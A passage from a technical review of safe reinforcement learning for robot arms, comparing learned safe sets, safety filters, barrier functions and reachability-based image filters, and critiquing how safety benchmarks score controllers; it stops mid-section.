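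Wilcox and colleagues varied these settings only on the block-pushing task. A lower limit on the probability of a violation generally led to fewer violations. Raising the safe-set threshold helped up to a point, but when it was too high, the planner pursued states that the classifier had wrongly scored highly. With one-step plans, the robot learned quickly but stopped improving because it could not move far enough from familiar states. Prediction errors made long plans less effective, and three-step plans gave the best balance.

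### Results on the two-link arm

The table gives averages and standard errors over ten training runs on the arm task. The rates cover all training episodes. AWAC is the comparison method that first learns from stored data.

| Method | Task success | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| LS3 | 0.870 ± 0.024 | 0.102 ± 0.027 |
| LS3 without the safe set | 0.736 ± 0.025 | 0.247 ± 0.027 |
| SACfD | 0.502 ± 0.072 | 0.146 ± 0.039 |
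| SACfD with Recovery RL | 0.473 ± 0.056 | 0.142 ± 0.031 |
| AWAC | 0.255 ± 0.089 | 0.398 ± 0.107 |

Removing the safe set had the clearest effect. The arm entered the zone 2.4 times as often without it, and the difference of 0.145 is nearly four times its standard error of about 0.04. Both versions had the same constraint classifier, so the classifier and a three-step plan did not prevent the extra violations on their own. This fits the idea that the safe set helps the arm avoid violations beyond the end of its plan, although Wilcox and colleagues did not test whether the extra violations came from doomed states.

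The evidence that LS3 is safer than SACfD is much weaker. Their violation rates differ by 0.044, with a standard error of about 0.047, so the difference could easily be due to chance. So could the difference in violation rate between LS3 and SACfD with Recovery RL. LS3's advantage in task success is far too large to be due to chance.

LS3's violation rate was similar to SACfD's, and no higher, but LS3 reached the goal in far more episodes. If no episode counted as both a success and a violation, SACfD neither reached the goal nor entered the zone in about 35 per cent of episodes, compared with 3 per cent for LS3. Perhaps SACfD never got close to either in those episodes.

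Adding Recovery RL to SACfD hardly changed the results. Success fell from 0.502 to 0.473 and violations from 0.146 to 0.142, both well within the standard errors. A small effect is expected if the recovery policy gets at most one step of warning, as calculated. LS3 did better than Recovery RL with these settings, but the comparison is poor evidence about what a recovery policy could do on this arm with several steps of warning.

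Wilcox and colleagues note on their project page that SACfD, with or without Recovery RL, eventually matches LS3's performance. LS3 needs fewer episodes to reach that level, which matters most when each episode adds wear to a real robot or risks damage.

### Routing a cable on a real robot

Wilcox and colleagues also tested LS3 on a da Vinci surgical robot. The robot holds one end of a red cable and has to guide it past a blue obstacle to a green target. The planner has to predict how the rest of the cable will bend and drag as the robot moves the end.

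Each action is a small horizontal or vertical movement in the image plane, and an episode lasts 50 steps. The robot receives an image in which a program has picked out the cable from the background. LS3 considered 2,000 five-step plans and updated its networks after every five episodes. Wilcox and colleagues shifted and distorted the recorded images until they had more than 100,000 to train the encoder.

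The demonstrations took a long route well clear of the obstacle. LS3 soon found faster routes, while SACfD failed to learn the task with or without Recovery RL and violated the constraint more often than LS3. Wilcox and colleagues suggest that the other methods struggled because they did not use earlier successes to guide exploration. The Recovery RL settings were the same as on the simulated arm, so an exact critic would again give the recovery policy at most one step of warning.

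The experiment is useful evidence that the method works outside a simulator and with an object whose shape changes. But each method had only three training runs, the obstacle and target stayed in place, and the robot moved by displacements. The experiment did not test whether a learned safe set can keep a heavy, fast-moving arm out of a region when avoiding it takes many steps.

### Why a learned safe set carries no guarantee

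LS3 builds on control methods that do offer guarantees. In work from 2018 and 2019, Rosolia and Borrelli used stored successful states to ensure that a controller would always have an acceptable plan, provided the system met certain conditions. The argument is short for a system that is known exactly and always responds the same way to the same input.

Suppose a three-step plan avoids the forbidden region and ends in a state from which an earlier episode reached the goal. After the controller takes the first action, two steps remain. It can then add the action that the earlier episode took from the plan's final state, which gives a new three-step plan that also ends in a state from which that episode reached the goal. The controller can repeat this until it reaches the goal, so it always has a safe plan.

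The argument holds only if every part of it is exactly true, and LS3 approximates every part. The dynamics model may predict the wrong final state. The safe-set classifier may accept a state that no successful episode visited, leaving no recorded action to continue with. The constraint classifier may miss a forbidden state, and the planner allows a 0.2 chance of a violation even when the classifier is right. Wilcox and colleagues acknowledge that such methods give up the theoretical guarantees to handle practical problems.

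Searching through many plans makes classifier errors more dangerous. Suppose a planner considers 1,000 plans that all end outside the true safe set, and the classifier wrongly accepts 1 per cent of them. The planner then chooses from about ten plans, all of them unsafe. A classifier that is 99 per cent accurate on randomly chosen plans can be wrong about every plan it accepts.

More data would reduce these errors, especially data from where the planner has been wrong. LS3 collects such data as it trains, but each correction may require a violation. LS3 also has no separate emergency action such as braking. The planner lowers a plan's score for breaking a constraint, so if every plan is likely to enter the zone, it still picks the one with the best score and the arm carries out its first action.

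## Methods that correct each action before it is executed

A safety filter checks every action a policy proposes and corrects it if it would lead to a violation. Recovery RL hands control to a recovery policy, whose action may be quite different from the one the task policy proposed, whereas most of the filters below look for the smallest change that makes the proposed action acceptable. These filters work with any policy, or even a person controlling the robot remotely, but most need distances or equations of motion that LS3 does not have.

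### A learned linear correction

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, added a "safety layer" to the end of a policy network. It applies to any measured quantity that must stay under a limit, such as a temperature or the position of an arm's tip in front of a wall. Let y be the current value, y_max the limit and a the action. A small neural network takes the state and outputs g, a list of numbers that describe how strongly each part of the action changes y during the next step:

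y_next ≈ y + g · a

The closest acceptable action to a proposal a_p then follows from two lines of arithmetic:

m = max( 0, ( y + g · a_p − y_max ) / ( g · g ) )

a = a_p − m g

Suppose the tip is at 0.48 metres and must not pass a wall at 0.50 metres. During one step, a unit of torque at the shoulder moves the tip 0.03 metres towards the wall, and a unit at the elbow moves it 0.04 metres. The policy proposes one unit at each joint, which would take the tip to 0.55 metres. The formula gives m = 0.05 / 0.0025 = 20, so the corrected torques are 0.4 at the shoulder and 0.2 at the elbow, and the tip stops at 0.50 metres. The elbow's torque is reduced more because each unit of it moves the tip further.

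Dalal and colleagues trained g on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. When they instead chose one random action for each episode and repeated it throughout, the network predicted y more accurately but the safety layer worked less well. They concluded that the training data had to come from wide exploration.

The safety layer was tested on four simulated tasks. In two, the policy set the velocity of a ball in a box, and in the other two it controlled the thrusters of a spaceship between walls. With the safety layer, the policy committed no violations in any of the ten training runs on each task. Policies trained instead with penalties for coming close to a boundary committed many violations at all six margins tested. On the spaceship tasks, only the policy with the safety layer learned to reach the target.

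The count of zero excludes the random episodes used to train g, some of which could end by crossing a boundary. It also depends on a safety margin: the layer began correcting the spaceship's actions 0.05 units from the walls of a corridor 1 unit wide, which left room to brake. For an arm whose tip can brake at 2 m/s², a 5 cm margin is enough only up to about 0.45 m/s (√(2 × 2 × 0.05)). At higher speeds, a correction based only on the next step can come too late.

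None of the tasks used an arm, and two of the method's assumptions would fit an arm poorly. The formula handles one active limit at a time, which is reasonable for a ball near a wall, but an arm's elbow can be close to one obstacle while its tip is close to another. The formula also ignores limits on the action, so the corrected torque may be more than the motor can supply. The designer does not need equations of motion, but does need a measurement of y at every step. The correction is exact for the learned linear model, but the real system is not guaranteed to follow that model.

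### Control barrier functions

Dalal and colleagues' layer lets the tip use up all the remaining distance in a single step. A control barrier function limits how fast the tip may approach. Let h(s) be a function that is positive in allowed states, zero on the boundary and negative in forbidden states, such as the signed distance to a zone. The condition is:

dh/dt ≥ −α h

The designer chooses α. If α is 10 per second, a tip 10 cm from the zone may approach at up to 1 metre per second, and a tip 1 cm away at up to 0.1 metres per second. If a tip always approaches at the maximum allowed speed, its distance from the zone after t seconds is h(0)e^(−αt), which shrinks but never reaches zero. A slower approach leaves more distance, so a tip that starts outside the zone stays outside.

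To enforce this, a program needs the robot's equations of motion. For most robots they have the form ds/dt = f(s) + G(s)u, where f describes how the state changes without a command and G how the command u affects it. The chain rule gives:

dh/dt = ∇h · f + ∇h · G u

At any given moment the program can calculate everything here except u, so the condition is linear in u. The filter then finds the command closest to the policy's proposal u_p:

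minimise over u: |u − u_p|²

subject to: ∇h · ( f + G u ) ≥ −α h

A problem with a squared objective and linear conditions is called a quadratic program, and standard software solves it quickly. With one condition, the solution has the same form as the safety layer's formula. The program can also include many conditions, along with limits on the command.

### Why torque control needs a second condition

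Suppose x is the tip's distance from the zone, v is its velocity (negative when the tip approaches) and the command u is its acceleration. If h = x, then dh/dt = v, which does not depend on u. A command changes the acceleration at once but the velocity only gradually, so if the tip is already approaching too fast, no command can satisfy the condition at that moment.

The usual solution is to apply the same idea twice. Let h₂ = v + α₁x, which is at least zero when the original condition holds, and require dh₂/dt ≥ −α₂h₂. Since dh₂/dt = u + α₁v, this gives:

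u ≥ −(α₁ + α₂)v − α₁α₂x

This condition does contain the command. With both constants set to 10 per second, a tip approaching at 0.4 m/s is allowed to keep its speed when it is 8 cm away, but it must brake at 2 m/s² at 6 cm and at 4 m/s² at 4 cm.

These settings cause two kinds of error for an arm that can brake at only 2 m/s². At 5 cm, the condition requires braking at 3 m/s², so the program has no solution, although the arm could still stop within 4 cm. The opposite error, accepting an unsafe state, is worse. At 10 cm and 1 m/s, h₂ is zero, so the state counts as acceptable, but the arm needs 25 cm to stop and cannot avoid entering the forbidden region.

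A barrier function therefore guarantees safety only if the motors can always deliver the acceleration it requires. A tip approaching at the highest speed h₂ allows must brake at α₁²x, so a lower α₁ reduces the braking required. With α₁ = 2, braking at 2 m/s² is enough anywhere within 50 cm of the zone. But this also limits a tip 4 cm away to an approach speed of 0.08 m/s, a fifth of the speed from which braking at 2 m/s² could stop it before the zone.

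### Barrier functions on simulated arms

Alyaseen, Atanasov and Cortés (2025), in *Safe Control of Second-Order Systems with Linear Constraints*, worked through this trade-off for an arm much like the one in LS3. It has two joints, moves in a plane under torque control and must not hit a wall. They describe the allowed joint angles as a hexagon. With h for the distance from one of its sides, they require both h ≥ 0 and:

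dh/dt + γh − ε ≥ 0

With γ set to 10 and ε to 0.1, the arm may stand still only where h is at least 0.01, if h is in radians, and at the limit itself it must already be moving away. The tighter rule restricts the arm's velocity, but every position inside the hexagon or on its edge is still allowed at some velocity.

Alyaseen and colleagues prove that this works with limited torque if γ is small enough and the motors can do more than hold the arm up against gravity. For an arm that moves in a horizontal plane, any torque limit is enough. In their simulations, a lower γ reduced torque and speed.

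They also simulated a reference motion that left the hexagon, and the filtered arm stayed inside it. One simulated motion is only a demonstration, so the method's main support is the proof. The proof assumes exact equations of motion, a controller that acts continuously, and limits that are straight lines in joint angles. A disc-shaped stay-out zone has a curved edge in those coordinates, so a designer would have to enclose the zone in a straight-sided shape and give up some allowed positions.

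Morton and Pavone (2025), in *Safe, Task-Consistent Manipulation with Operational Space Control Barrier Functions*, applied barrier functions to a whole simulated Panda arm with seven joints. They represent the arm as 21 spheres. The distance from one of these to a spherical obstacle is the distance between their centres minus both radii, which makes a whole-arm check cheap. Their largest set of conditions contains:

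- 126 that keep the spheres inside a box, one for each sphere and side
- 21 that keep the spheres away from an obstacle
- 14 for the upper and lower limits of the joints
- 6 that keep the gripper inside a box
- 1 that avoids poses in which the arm cannot move its gripper in some direction

With all 168 conditions and the full equations of motion, the filter ran 1,890 times per second on average. A person steered the arm towards each limit by remote control, and the arm crossed none of them. In a cluttered scene, each obstacle adds 21 conditions. The torque version of the filter maintained 1,000 updates per second with more than 400 conditions, or about 19 obstacles.

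Morton and Pavone also changed what the filter minimises, because the smallest change in torque does not always produce the smallest change in the arm's motion. If the target moves deeper into a forbidden area while the gripper waits at the edge, a filter that minimises changes in joint motion can make the gripper slide along the edge. A filter that accounts for only the gripper can make the elbow swing about. Their objective includes the gripper's acceleration and the remaining freedom in the joints, which removes most of this unnecessary movement.

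In a comparison of velocity and torque control during a fast straight-line motion, both versions of the filter kept the gripper inside the allowed area. But the velocity filter sometimes output velocities that the motors could not reach in time, and the gripper left its line.

The filter is impressively fast, but its guarantee is weaker than the term "barrier function" suggests. With many conditions and limited torque, the conditions can conflict and leave the program without a solution. Morton and Pavone therefore let the program break a condition for a large penalty, and they acknowledge that the filter then usually enforces safety but does not guarantee it. The filter also needs the arm's masses and dimensions and the position of every obstacle. All the tests were in simulation.

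### Braking to a stop as the test of safety

Instead of tuning constants such as α₁, a method can check directly whether the arm can still stop. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Viability-Preserving Passive Torque Control*, call a state viable if some sequence of accelerations keeps the arm within its limits forever. Viable states are hard to calculate for a whole arm, so the researchers use a stricter test. A state passes if the arm would stop without a collision when every joint brakes as hard as possible.

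If the arm can brake at 2 m/s², a tip 5 cm from the zone moving at 0.4 m/s passes the braking test, and a tip 10 cm away moving at 1 m/s fails. The barrier function with constants of 10 misclassified both states. The braking test is still conservative, because it rejects states in which the arm could avoid a collision by steering but not by braking.

The joints of a braking arm stop at different times, so the tip follows a curve, and a program has to check the whole path. For external obstacles, Zhang and colleagues calculate the smallest distance between the arm and the obstacle along that path. For collisions between parts of the arm, they simulated braking from 3 million states and trained a network to predict which states are viable, meaning that the arm can stop without hitting itself. The network classified 99.27 per cent of test states correctly and recognised 99.74 per cent of the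 viable ones. They do not report the share of non-viable states that the network accepts, which is the more important error. If half the test states were viable, that share would be about 1.2 per cent.

When the arm is close to failing the test, the filter also requires that the network's score or the braking distance to an obstacle not get worse during the next step. Both depend on velocity as well as position, so torque affects them immediately and the filter does not need a second-order condition.

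Zhang and colleagues compared their controller with CPIC, an earlier controller that uses barrier functions, on a simulated Panda arm. With all limits active, their controller ran 155 times per second and CPIC ran 66 times, averaged over five runs. Theirs was faster even though it checked the whole arm against obstacles, while their copy of CPIC checked only the last three links. The gripper's path was also shorter with their controller, at 1.19 metres compared with 1.59.

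When people pushed a real Panda arm towards an obstacle, the arm stopped before touching it. The arm also moved out of the way of an approaching ball and pressed the switch of a desk lamp under rough remote guidance. These demonstrations were reported without counts of attempts or failures, and a motion capture system supplied the obstacles' positions. The method needs an accurate model of the arm's dynamics, which Zhang and colleagues name as its main limitation. Even with a perfect model, the method does not strictly guarantee that the arm avoids external obstacles, because the program can relax the obstacle condition in exchange for a penalty.

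### Letting the policy move only along the constraint

*Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* uses ATACOM ("acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold"), a method that limits the policy to safe actions. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains how ATACOM works and extends it.

Write the constraint as k(s) ≤ 0. ATACOM adds a slack variable μ, which measures the room left before the boundary, so that k(s) + μ = 0. The pairs of s and μ that satisfy this equation form a surface, and the arm is safe as long as it stays on that surface. The full command, for the arm and the slack together, has three parts:

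command = −J⁺ψ − λJ⁺c + B u

Here c is k + μ, which is zero on the surface, and ψ is the rate at which k would change without a command. J describes how the command affects c, and its pseudoinverse J⁺ gives the smallest command that has a given effect. The term with ψ cancels drift, such as momentum that carries the arm towards the boundary. The term with c pulls the arm back if it has left the surface, and λ (not the Lagrange multiplier) sets the strength of the pull. B contains the directions along the surface, and the policy's output u only determines the motion along them.

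Suppose the policy sets the velocity of a tip at a distance x from the zone, so k = −x and μ = x. Magliano and colleagues make the slack change at a rate of α = exp(βμ) − 1 times its own command. If B is a direction of length 1, staying on the surface requires:

tip velocity = proposed velocity × α / √(1 + α²)

With an invented β of 20 per metre, this factor is:

| Distance from the zone | Share of the proposed velocity |
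|---|---|
| 15 cm | 1.00 |
| 5 cm | 0.86 |
| 1 cm | 0.22 |
| 0.5 cm | 0.10 |

In the plane, the correction reduces only movement across the edge and leaves movement parallel to it unchanged. A lower β makes the slowdown begin farther from the edge.

The original version slows movement away from the zone by the same factor. At 0.5 cm from the zone, it reduces a proposed retreat speed of 0.4 metres per second to 0.04, so an arm that comes close to the boundary tends to stay there. Magliano and colleagues' directional constraints remove this effect. After cancelling the drift, the program calculates whether the proposed action would bring the arm closer to each constraint. If not, it sets α for that constraint to a large number, which makes the factor practically 1.

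### Small violations between time steps

Even with an exact model, a controller that acts in discrete steps can cross the boundary slightly, because a movement that starts parallel to the boundary may not stay parallel throughout the step. For example, when an arm's joints turn at constant speeds, the tip follows a curve, so it can start along a straight table edge and drift over it.

Suppose the tip moves at 1 metre per second on a curve with a radius of 0.5 metres, and each step lasts 0.02 seconds. In one step it departs from the straight line by about (1 × 0.02)² / (2 × 0.5) = 0.0004 metres, or 0.4 mm. If the return term removes half of the existing violation per step, the tip settles 0.8 mm over the edge. Halving the duration of each step halves this violation to 0.4 mm. Errors this small hardly matter on an air hockey table, and a margin of a few millimetres would cover them.

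Errors can be larger when the model omits part of the system. In one of Magliano and colleagues' tasks, a simulated KUKA arm must hit a puck towards a goal while staying within its joint limits and the edges of the table, and keeping its links above minimum heights. The policy outputs joint velocities, and a separate controller turns them into torques. ATACOM's model does not include that controller, and Magliano and colleagues suspect that this omission causes small violations when the arm moves fast.

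Each method was trained 15 times. On the KUKA arm, policies with directional constraints learned faster, hit the puck harder and scored more often than those with the original ATACOM. SAC, a standard algorithm, could not learn this task without information about the constraints. On a simpler planar arm controlled by acceleration, SAC did better at the task than ATACOM with directional constraints, but SAC's final policy still broke the limits.

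Both versions of ATACOM kept violations close to zero. The directional version violated the limits more than the other early in training, because it restricts the arm less, but usually by the same amount or less later on. Magliano and colleagues reported only curves of the total amount by which the arm exceeded its limits, so the share of episodes with a violation is unknown.

All of these results come from simulation. An earlier version of ATACOM has fine-tuned air hockey policies on a real robot, and Magliano and colleagues want to train policies from scratch on one. The method needs a formula for every constraint, a model of the robot's motion, and usually at least as many independent joint commands as active constraints. Its guarantee assumes that the model and the formulas are perfect. A variant called D-ATACOM learns the constraint from data instead of needing a formula, but the learned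 constraint can be wrong. Directional constraints made D-ATACOM learn faster on the planar arm under velocity control but had no clear effect under acceleration control.

### Computing doomed states inside an image model

Some failures, such as a robot arm spilling sweets out of an open bag, are easy to see but hard to write as a formula. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a latent safety filter meant to prevent such spills. The filter learns from camera images which states make failure unavoidable.

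It uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory. Let ℓ(s) be positive in allowed states and negative in forbidden ones. The value of a state is:

V(s) = min( ℓ(s), max over a of V(s_next) )

Suppose an allowed state has ℓ = 0.2 and two actions, which lead to states with values of −0.1 and −0.3. The better action gives −0.1, so V is −0.1 and the state is doomed. If a third action led to a state with a value of 0.15, V would be 0.15 and the arm could still stay out of the forbidden region. V depends only on the best available action, so the same filter can protect any policy, whereas a safety critic estimates the risk under the policies that collected its data.

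Programs can calculate V exactly on a grid when the state has only a few variables. For images, Nakamura and colleagues train a world model on recordings and train a classifier on labelled images to supply ℓ. Reinforcement learning then finds V and a safety policy using only the world model's predictions, so this stage causes no further violations on the robot. In use, the filter predicts the result of each proposed action. The robot takes the action if the predicted value is above a threshold, and otherwise the safety policy takes over.

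To make the learning converge, they add a discount γ:

V(s) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min( ℓ(s), max over a of V(s_next) )

The discount factor γ limits how early the filter can react, as it does for a safety critic. If ℓ is 1 in allowed states and −1 in forbidden ones, a state n steps before an unavoidable violation has V = 1 − 2γⁿ. With γ = 0.95, V is negative only in the last 13 steps before the violation. Raising the threshold from zero to 0.4, the value Nakamura and colleagues use for simulated manipulation, extends the warning to 23 steps.

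They first tested the filter on a simulated car that drives at a constant speed and has to steer around an obstacle, because the exact answer to this problem is known. From 250 starting states in which a collision was avoidable, the image-based safety policy avoided it in 240, compared with 246 for a version that received the true state. When the training data contained no right turns, the filter wrongly classified a collision as unavoidable in states where only a right turn could prevent it. This error was cautious, but it shows how gaps in the recordings cause errors in V.

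In a second simulation, a robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch or tilt the red blocks but not topple them. The table gives the results for 50 starting positions. The safety critic in the comparison used the same world model and classifier.

| Filter | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Safety critic, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
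| Safety critic, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The clearest result is that the safety critic was sensitive to its threshold. Halving the threshold stopped the robot from finishing most attempts. The evidence that the latent filter reduced violations is weaker. The robot toppled blocks in 10 attempts with the latent filter, 14 with the better-performing critic and 18 with no filter. With 50 attempts, the difference between 10 and 14 could easily be due to chance, and the difference between 10 and 18 is only suggestive.

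One recorded failure shows the difference between forbidden and doomed states. V marked the state as doomed at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip. The classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when the blocks had fallen.

### Spilled sweets on a Franka arm

For the real arm, a Franka Research 3, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,000 runs with random actions, another 150 in which a person lifted the bag safely, and another 150 in which sweets spilled. They labelled the images by hand. The filter used two cameras and acted 15 times per second.

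They then trained a deliberately poor policy on demonstrations that lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed so that nothing fell out. With an open bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 attempts. With the filter, it spilled sweets in 4, and in 3 of those only one sweet fell out. This drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The filter did not hinder a well-trained policy, which spilled one sweet in 15 attempts with or without it.

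When a person operated the arm, the filter blocked a sharp upward pull on the closed end of the bag but only slowed a sideways movement. It did not intervene when the person held the bag by its open end. The designers had not written any rule about which end to hold.

Nakamura and colleagues say that the practical method offers no guarantee, and its spill rate was 4 in 15. In theory, even an exact V would guarantee that the robot avoids failure only to the extent that the world model and the classifier represent the world correctly. The designer does not need equations or distances, but does need recordings that include failures, because the filter cannot prevent an outcome that the model has never learned to predict.

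The filter still prevented spills when the appearance changed, as with Skittles bags in new colours or a black cloth on the table. It failed with classic and peanut M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image encoder recognised these as similar bags, and that the model wrongly predicted they would move like the Skittles bags.

### Unfamiliar situations, new constraints and smoother corrections

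Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, try to deal with such errors by treating uncertainty as a hazard in itself. They add the uncertainty in the world model's predictions to the latent state, and the filter steers the robot away from states where this uncertainty is too high. This lets the filter act before the robot reaches an unfamiliar situation.

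Seo and colleagues set the uncertainty threshold by conformal prediction, which calibrates it on data kept out of training. For example, a designer could choose the level that 95 per cent of familiar predictions stay below. This makes the rate of false alarms predictable in familiar situations, but does not guarantee that every unfamiliar situation will exceed the threshold. A stiff bag that looks like a soft one might not exceed it until the bag starts to move. Uncertainty is also an unreliable warning of hazards that the cameras cannot show, such as the overheating wax in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Seo and colleagues tested their filter in simulation and on a Franka arm, and report that it detected potentially unsafe situations early and proposed safe, familiar actions.

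A basic latent safety filter also has a fixed constraint. Making the arm keep away from a second object requires training V again. Nakamura and colleagues suggested making the constraint an input to V, so that one filter could cover many constraints. AnySafe (2025) takes this approach and lets the user set the constraint at run time. The world model still has to predict the new kind of failure correctly.

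Switching abruptly to the safety policy is another weakness, because that policy steers away from danger as strongly as it can and ignores the task. A smoother filter could apply a barrier condition to V, choosing the action closest to the proposal among those that satisfy:

V(s_next) ≥ (1 − κ) V(s)

With κ = 0.1, an action could use up at most a tenth of the remaining value in one step, so corrections would begin early and grow gradually. This works only if V falls steadily as danger approaches. Nakamura and colleagues train ℓ as a classifier, and their training penalty drops to zero once a safe state scores above a fixed margin. A state that barely clears the margin and one far from any failure can therefore have almost the same value. With V nearly flat until shortly before a failure, the smoother filter would also intervene late and abruptly. Smooth corrections from images therefore need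 labels or training methods that capture how close a state is to failure, as a signed distance does for an arm with a known stay-out zone.

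## How controllers are scored and where the scores mislead

Penalties, safety critics and safety filters are hard to compare across papers, partly because researchers score them in different ways. Suppose an arm trains for N = 200 episodes of 100 steps. It reaches the goal in G = 120 episodes and enters the forbidden zone in V = 30, including B = 10 in which it does both. The tip spends K = 90 steps in the zone altogether. These invented numbers give six different scores:

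| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate per episode | V / N | 0.15 |
| Cumulative violations in training | V, over all training episodes | 30 |
| Average cost, compared with a limit d | K / N | 0.45 |
| Cost rate | K / total number of steps | 0.0045 |
| Success without violation | (G − B) / N | 0.55 |
| Recovery RL's ratio | (G + 1) / (V + 1) | 3.9 |

The violation rate and the average cost can rank controllers differently, as they did for the imaginary Controllers A and B. The cumulative count suits training on real hardware, where each entry into a forbidden region may break something. The count grows with the length of training, so it is only comparable between methods trained for the same length of time.

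Most of these measures can describe either the training episodes or the finished controller. Wilcox and colleagues measured LS3's violation rates during training. They also tested the policy saved after each training episode in 100 attempts, ten for each of ten training runs, but reported only how often those attempts succeeded. How often the arm enters the zone after training is therefore unknown.

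### Safety Gym's rules for ranking and normalising

Ray and colleagues score a method on the average return and average cost of its final policy, and on its cost rate over all of training. They preferred the cost rate to a running total because it allows comparisons between training runs of different lengths. They concede that the average over a much longer run can hide a dangerous start, and that a run whose cost swings between 0 and 50 can have the same cost rate as one that stays at 25.

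They rank policies by two rules:

- A policy that exceeds the cost limit is worse than every policy that meets it.
- If two policies meet the limit after equal amounts of training, one dominates the other when it is better on return or cost rate and at least as good on the other measure.

These rules favor a robot that does nothing. A robot that never moves, and so never touches a hazard, ranks above one that does its task perfectly at a cost of 26 when the limit is 25. Its cost rate is zero, so no method that has ever caused a violation can dominate it. Ray and colleagues had argued that lowering cost below the limit makes a system no safer in any useful sense, but doing so still improves the ranking under the dominance rule. They counted all costs on the grounds that equal amounts of cost usually mean equal risk.

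To average scores over tasks, they divide each one by the result of plain PPO:

normalised return = J / J_PPO

normalised violation = max( 0, J_C − d ) / max( 10⁻⁶, J_C,PPO − d )

normalised cost rate = cost rate / cost rate of PPO

The normalised violation depends heavily on how far PPO exceeds the limit. Suppose the limit is 25 and a method has a cost of 35. If PPO's cost is 225, the method's normalised violation is 10 / 200 = 0.05. If PPO's cost is 30, it is 10 / 5 = 2, although the method is equally far over the limit. If PPO meets the limit, it is 10 million.

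An average score can also be unlike the score on any single robot. PPO-Lagrangian's normalised return of 0.24 in 2019 is the average of 0.35 on the point robot, 0.37 on the car and 0.00 on the four-legged Doggo.

Ji and colleagues avoid the problem with violations by dividing cost by the cost limit, but they still divide reward by PPO's reward. On one task, where a point robot pushes a box, a Lagrangian method called RCPO earned 5.3 times PPO's reward. That task raises RCPO's average ratio across the 20 navigation tasks in their table from 0.55 to 0.78 (both averages calculated from the published scores).

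### Controllers that look safe because they fail

The LS3 experiments contain a clear example of incompetence that looks like safety. The success and violation rates below are published averages over ten training runs, and the last two columns are calculated from them. Wilcox and colleagues do not report how many episodes contained both a success and a violation, so the rate of success without violation is given as a range, from the success rate minus the violation rate up to the success rate.

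| Task | Method | Success | Violation rate | Success ÷ violation rate | Success without violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | SACfD | 0.000 | 0.006 | 0 | 0 |
| Navigation | SACfD with Recovery RL | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Navigation | LS3 | 0.988 | 0.005 | 198 | 0.983 to 0.988 |
| Pushing | SACfD | 0.425 | 0.033 | 12.9 | 0.392 to 0.425 |
| Pushing | SACfD with Recovery RL | 0.466 | 0.054 | 8.6 | 0.412 to 0.466 |
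| Pushing | LS3 | 0.648 | 0.107 | 6.1 | 0.541 to 0.648 |

In the navigation task, SACfD never reached the goal and hit the obstacle in 0.6 per cent of episodes. LS3 reached the goal in 98.8 per cent and hit the obstacle in 0.5 per cent. Judged by violations alone, SACfD and LS3 are about equal, and SACfD with Recovery RL is the best of the three, even though it never completed the task either.

The pushing task is harder to judge because different measures favor different controllers. SACfD has about twice as many successes per violation as LS3, but LS3 has more successes without violation, regardless of how many violations occurred in successful runs. Wilcox and colleagues attribute SACfD's low violation rate to its low success rate, since a robot that makes little progress spends little time near danger. This is plausible, because a violation here means pushing a block off the table, and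 a robot that seldom moves the blocks will seldom push one off. However, they did not measure time near danger. Counting violations per step spent with a block close to the edge would test the explanation.

LS3 has 223 more successes and 74 more violations than SACfD per 1,000 episodes, or about three extra successes for each extra violation. LS3 is the better choice if a fallen block does less harm than three completed tasks are worth, and otherwise SACfD is.

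A controller that rarely completes its task can also be unsafe. AWAC completed the pushing task in only 0.6 per cent of episodes and had the highest violation rate of any method, at 13.8 per cent.

Safety-Gymnasium contains similar cases. When the Doggo robot had to reach goals among hazards, two of the constrained methods that Ji and colleagues tested scored 0.00 on both normalised reward and cost. CPO reached 30 per cent of PPO's reward, and its cost was half the limit. Ranking the methods by cost alone would put CPO behind the two that scored zero.

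Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) show in *SB-TRPO* how training can produce such timid policies when the cost limit is zero. In their example, a policy earns reward only by going to a second state, where one action is safe and another can cause a violation. The best policy goes there and chooses the safe action. An untrained policy sometimes chooses the unsafe one, so going there more often raises the cost. CPO therefore never increases the visits, even though it could learn to act safely once there. An arm whose goal lies just past a stay-out zone could get stuck in the same way.

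Their method requires each update to achieve only a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction available, which leaves room to learn the safe action. They prove that, when the number of states is finite, an idealised version reaches zero cost and the highest reward possible at that cost. The practical version is an approximation without that guarantee.

### The ratio of successes to violations

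Thananjeyan and colleagues scored Recovery RL by dividing its cumulative successes by its cumulative violations, and added 1 to each number to avoid dividing by zero. They also tuned every method to maximise this ratio. It combines two quantities that matter, and a method can't improve it much by failing. But it has some odd properties, which invented numbers make clear:

| Successes | Violations | Ratio |
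|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 5 | 8.5 |
| 500 | 50 | 9.8 |
| 100 | 0 | 101 |
| 100 | 1 | 50.5 |

A motionless robot scores 1, more than a robot with ten successes and 20 violations. If successes and violations both increase tenfold, the score hardly changes. The first violation in a run halves its score.

That sensitivity matters when researchers average the ratio over several training runs, because one lucky run can dominate the average. If two runs each have 100 successes, one with no violations and one with nine, their ratios are 101 and 10.1, which average about 56. Pooling the two runs' successes and violations before taking the ratio gives 201 / 10, or about 20. Thananjeyan and colleagues also plot successes and violations separately, so readers can check whether a high ratio comes from more successes or fewer violations.

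### Risk per step and risk per episode

A small risk at each step can become a large one over an episode. If each of T steps has an independent probability p of a violation, the probability of at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)^T

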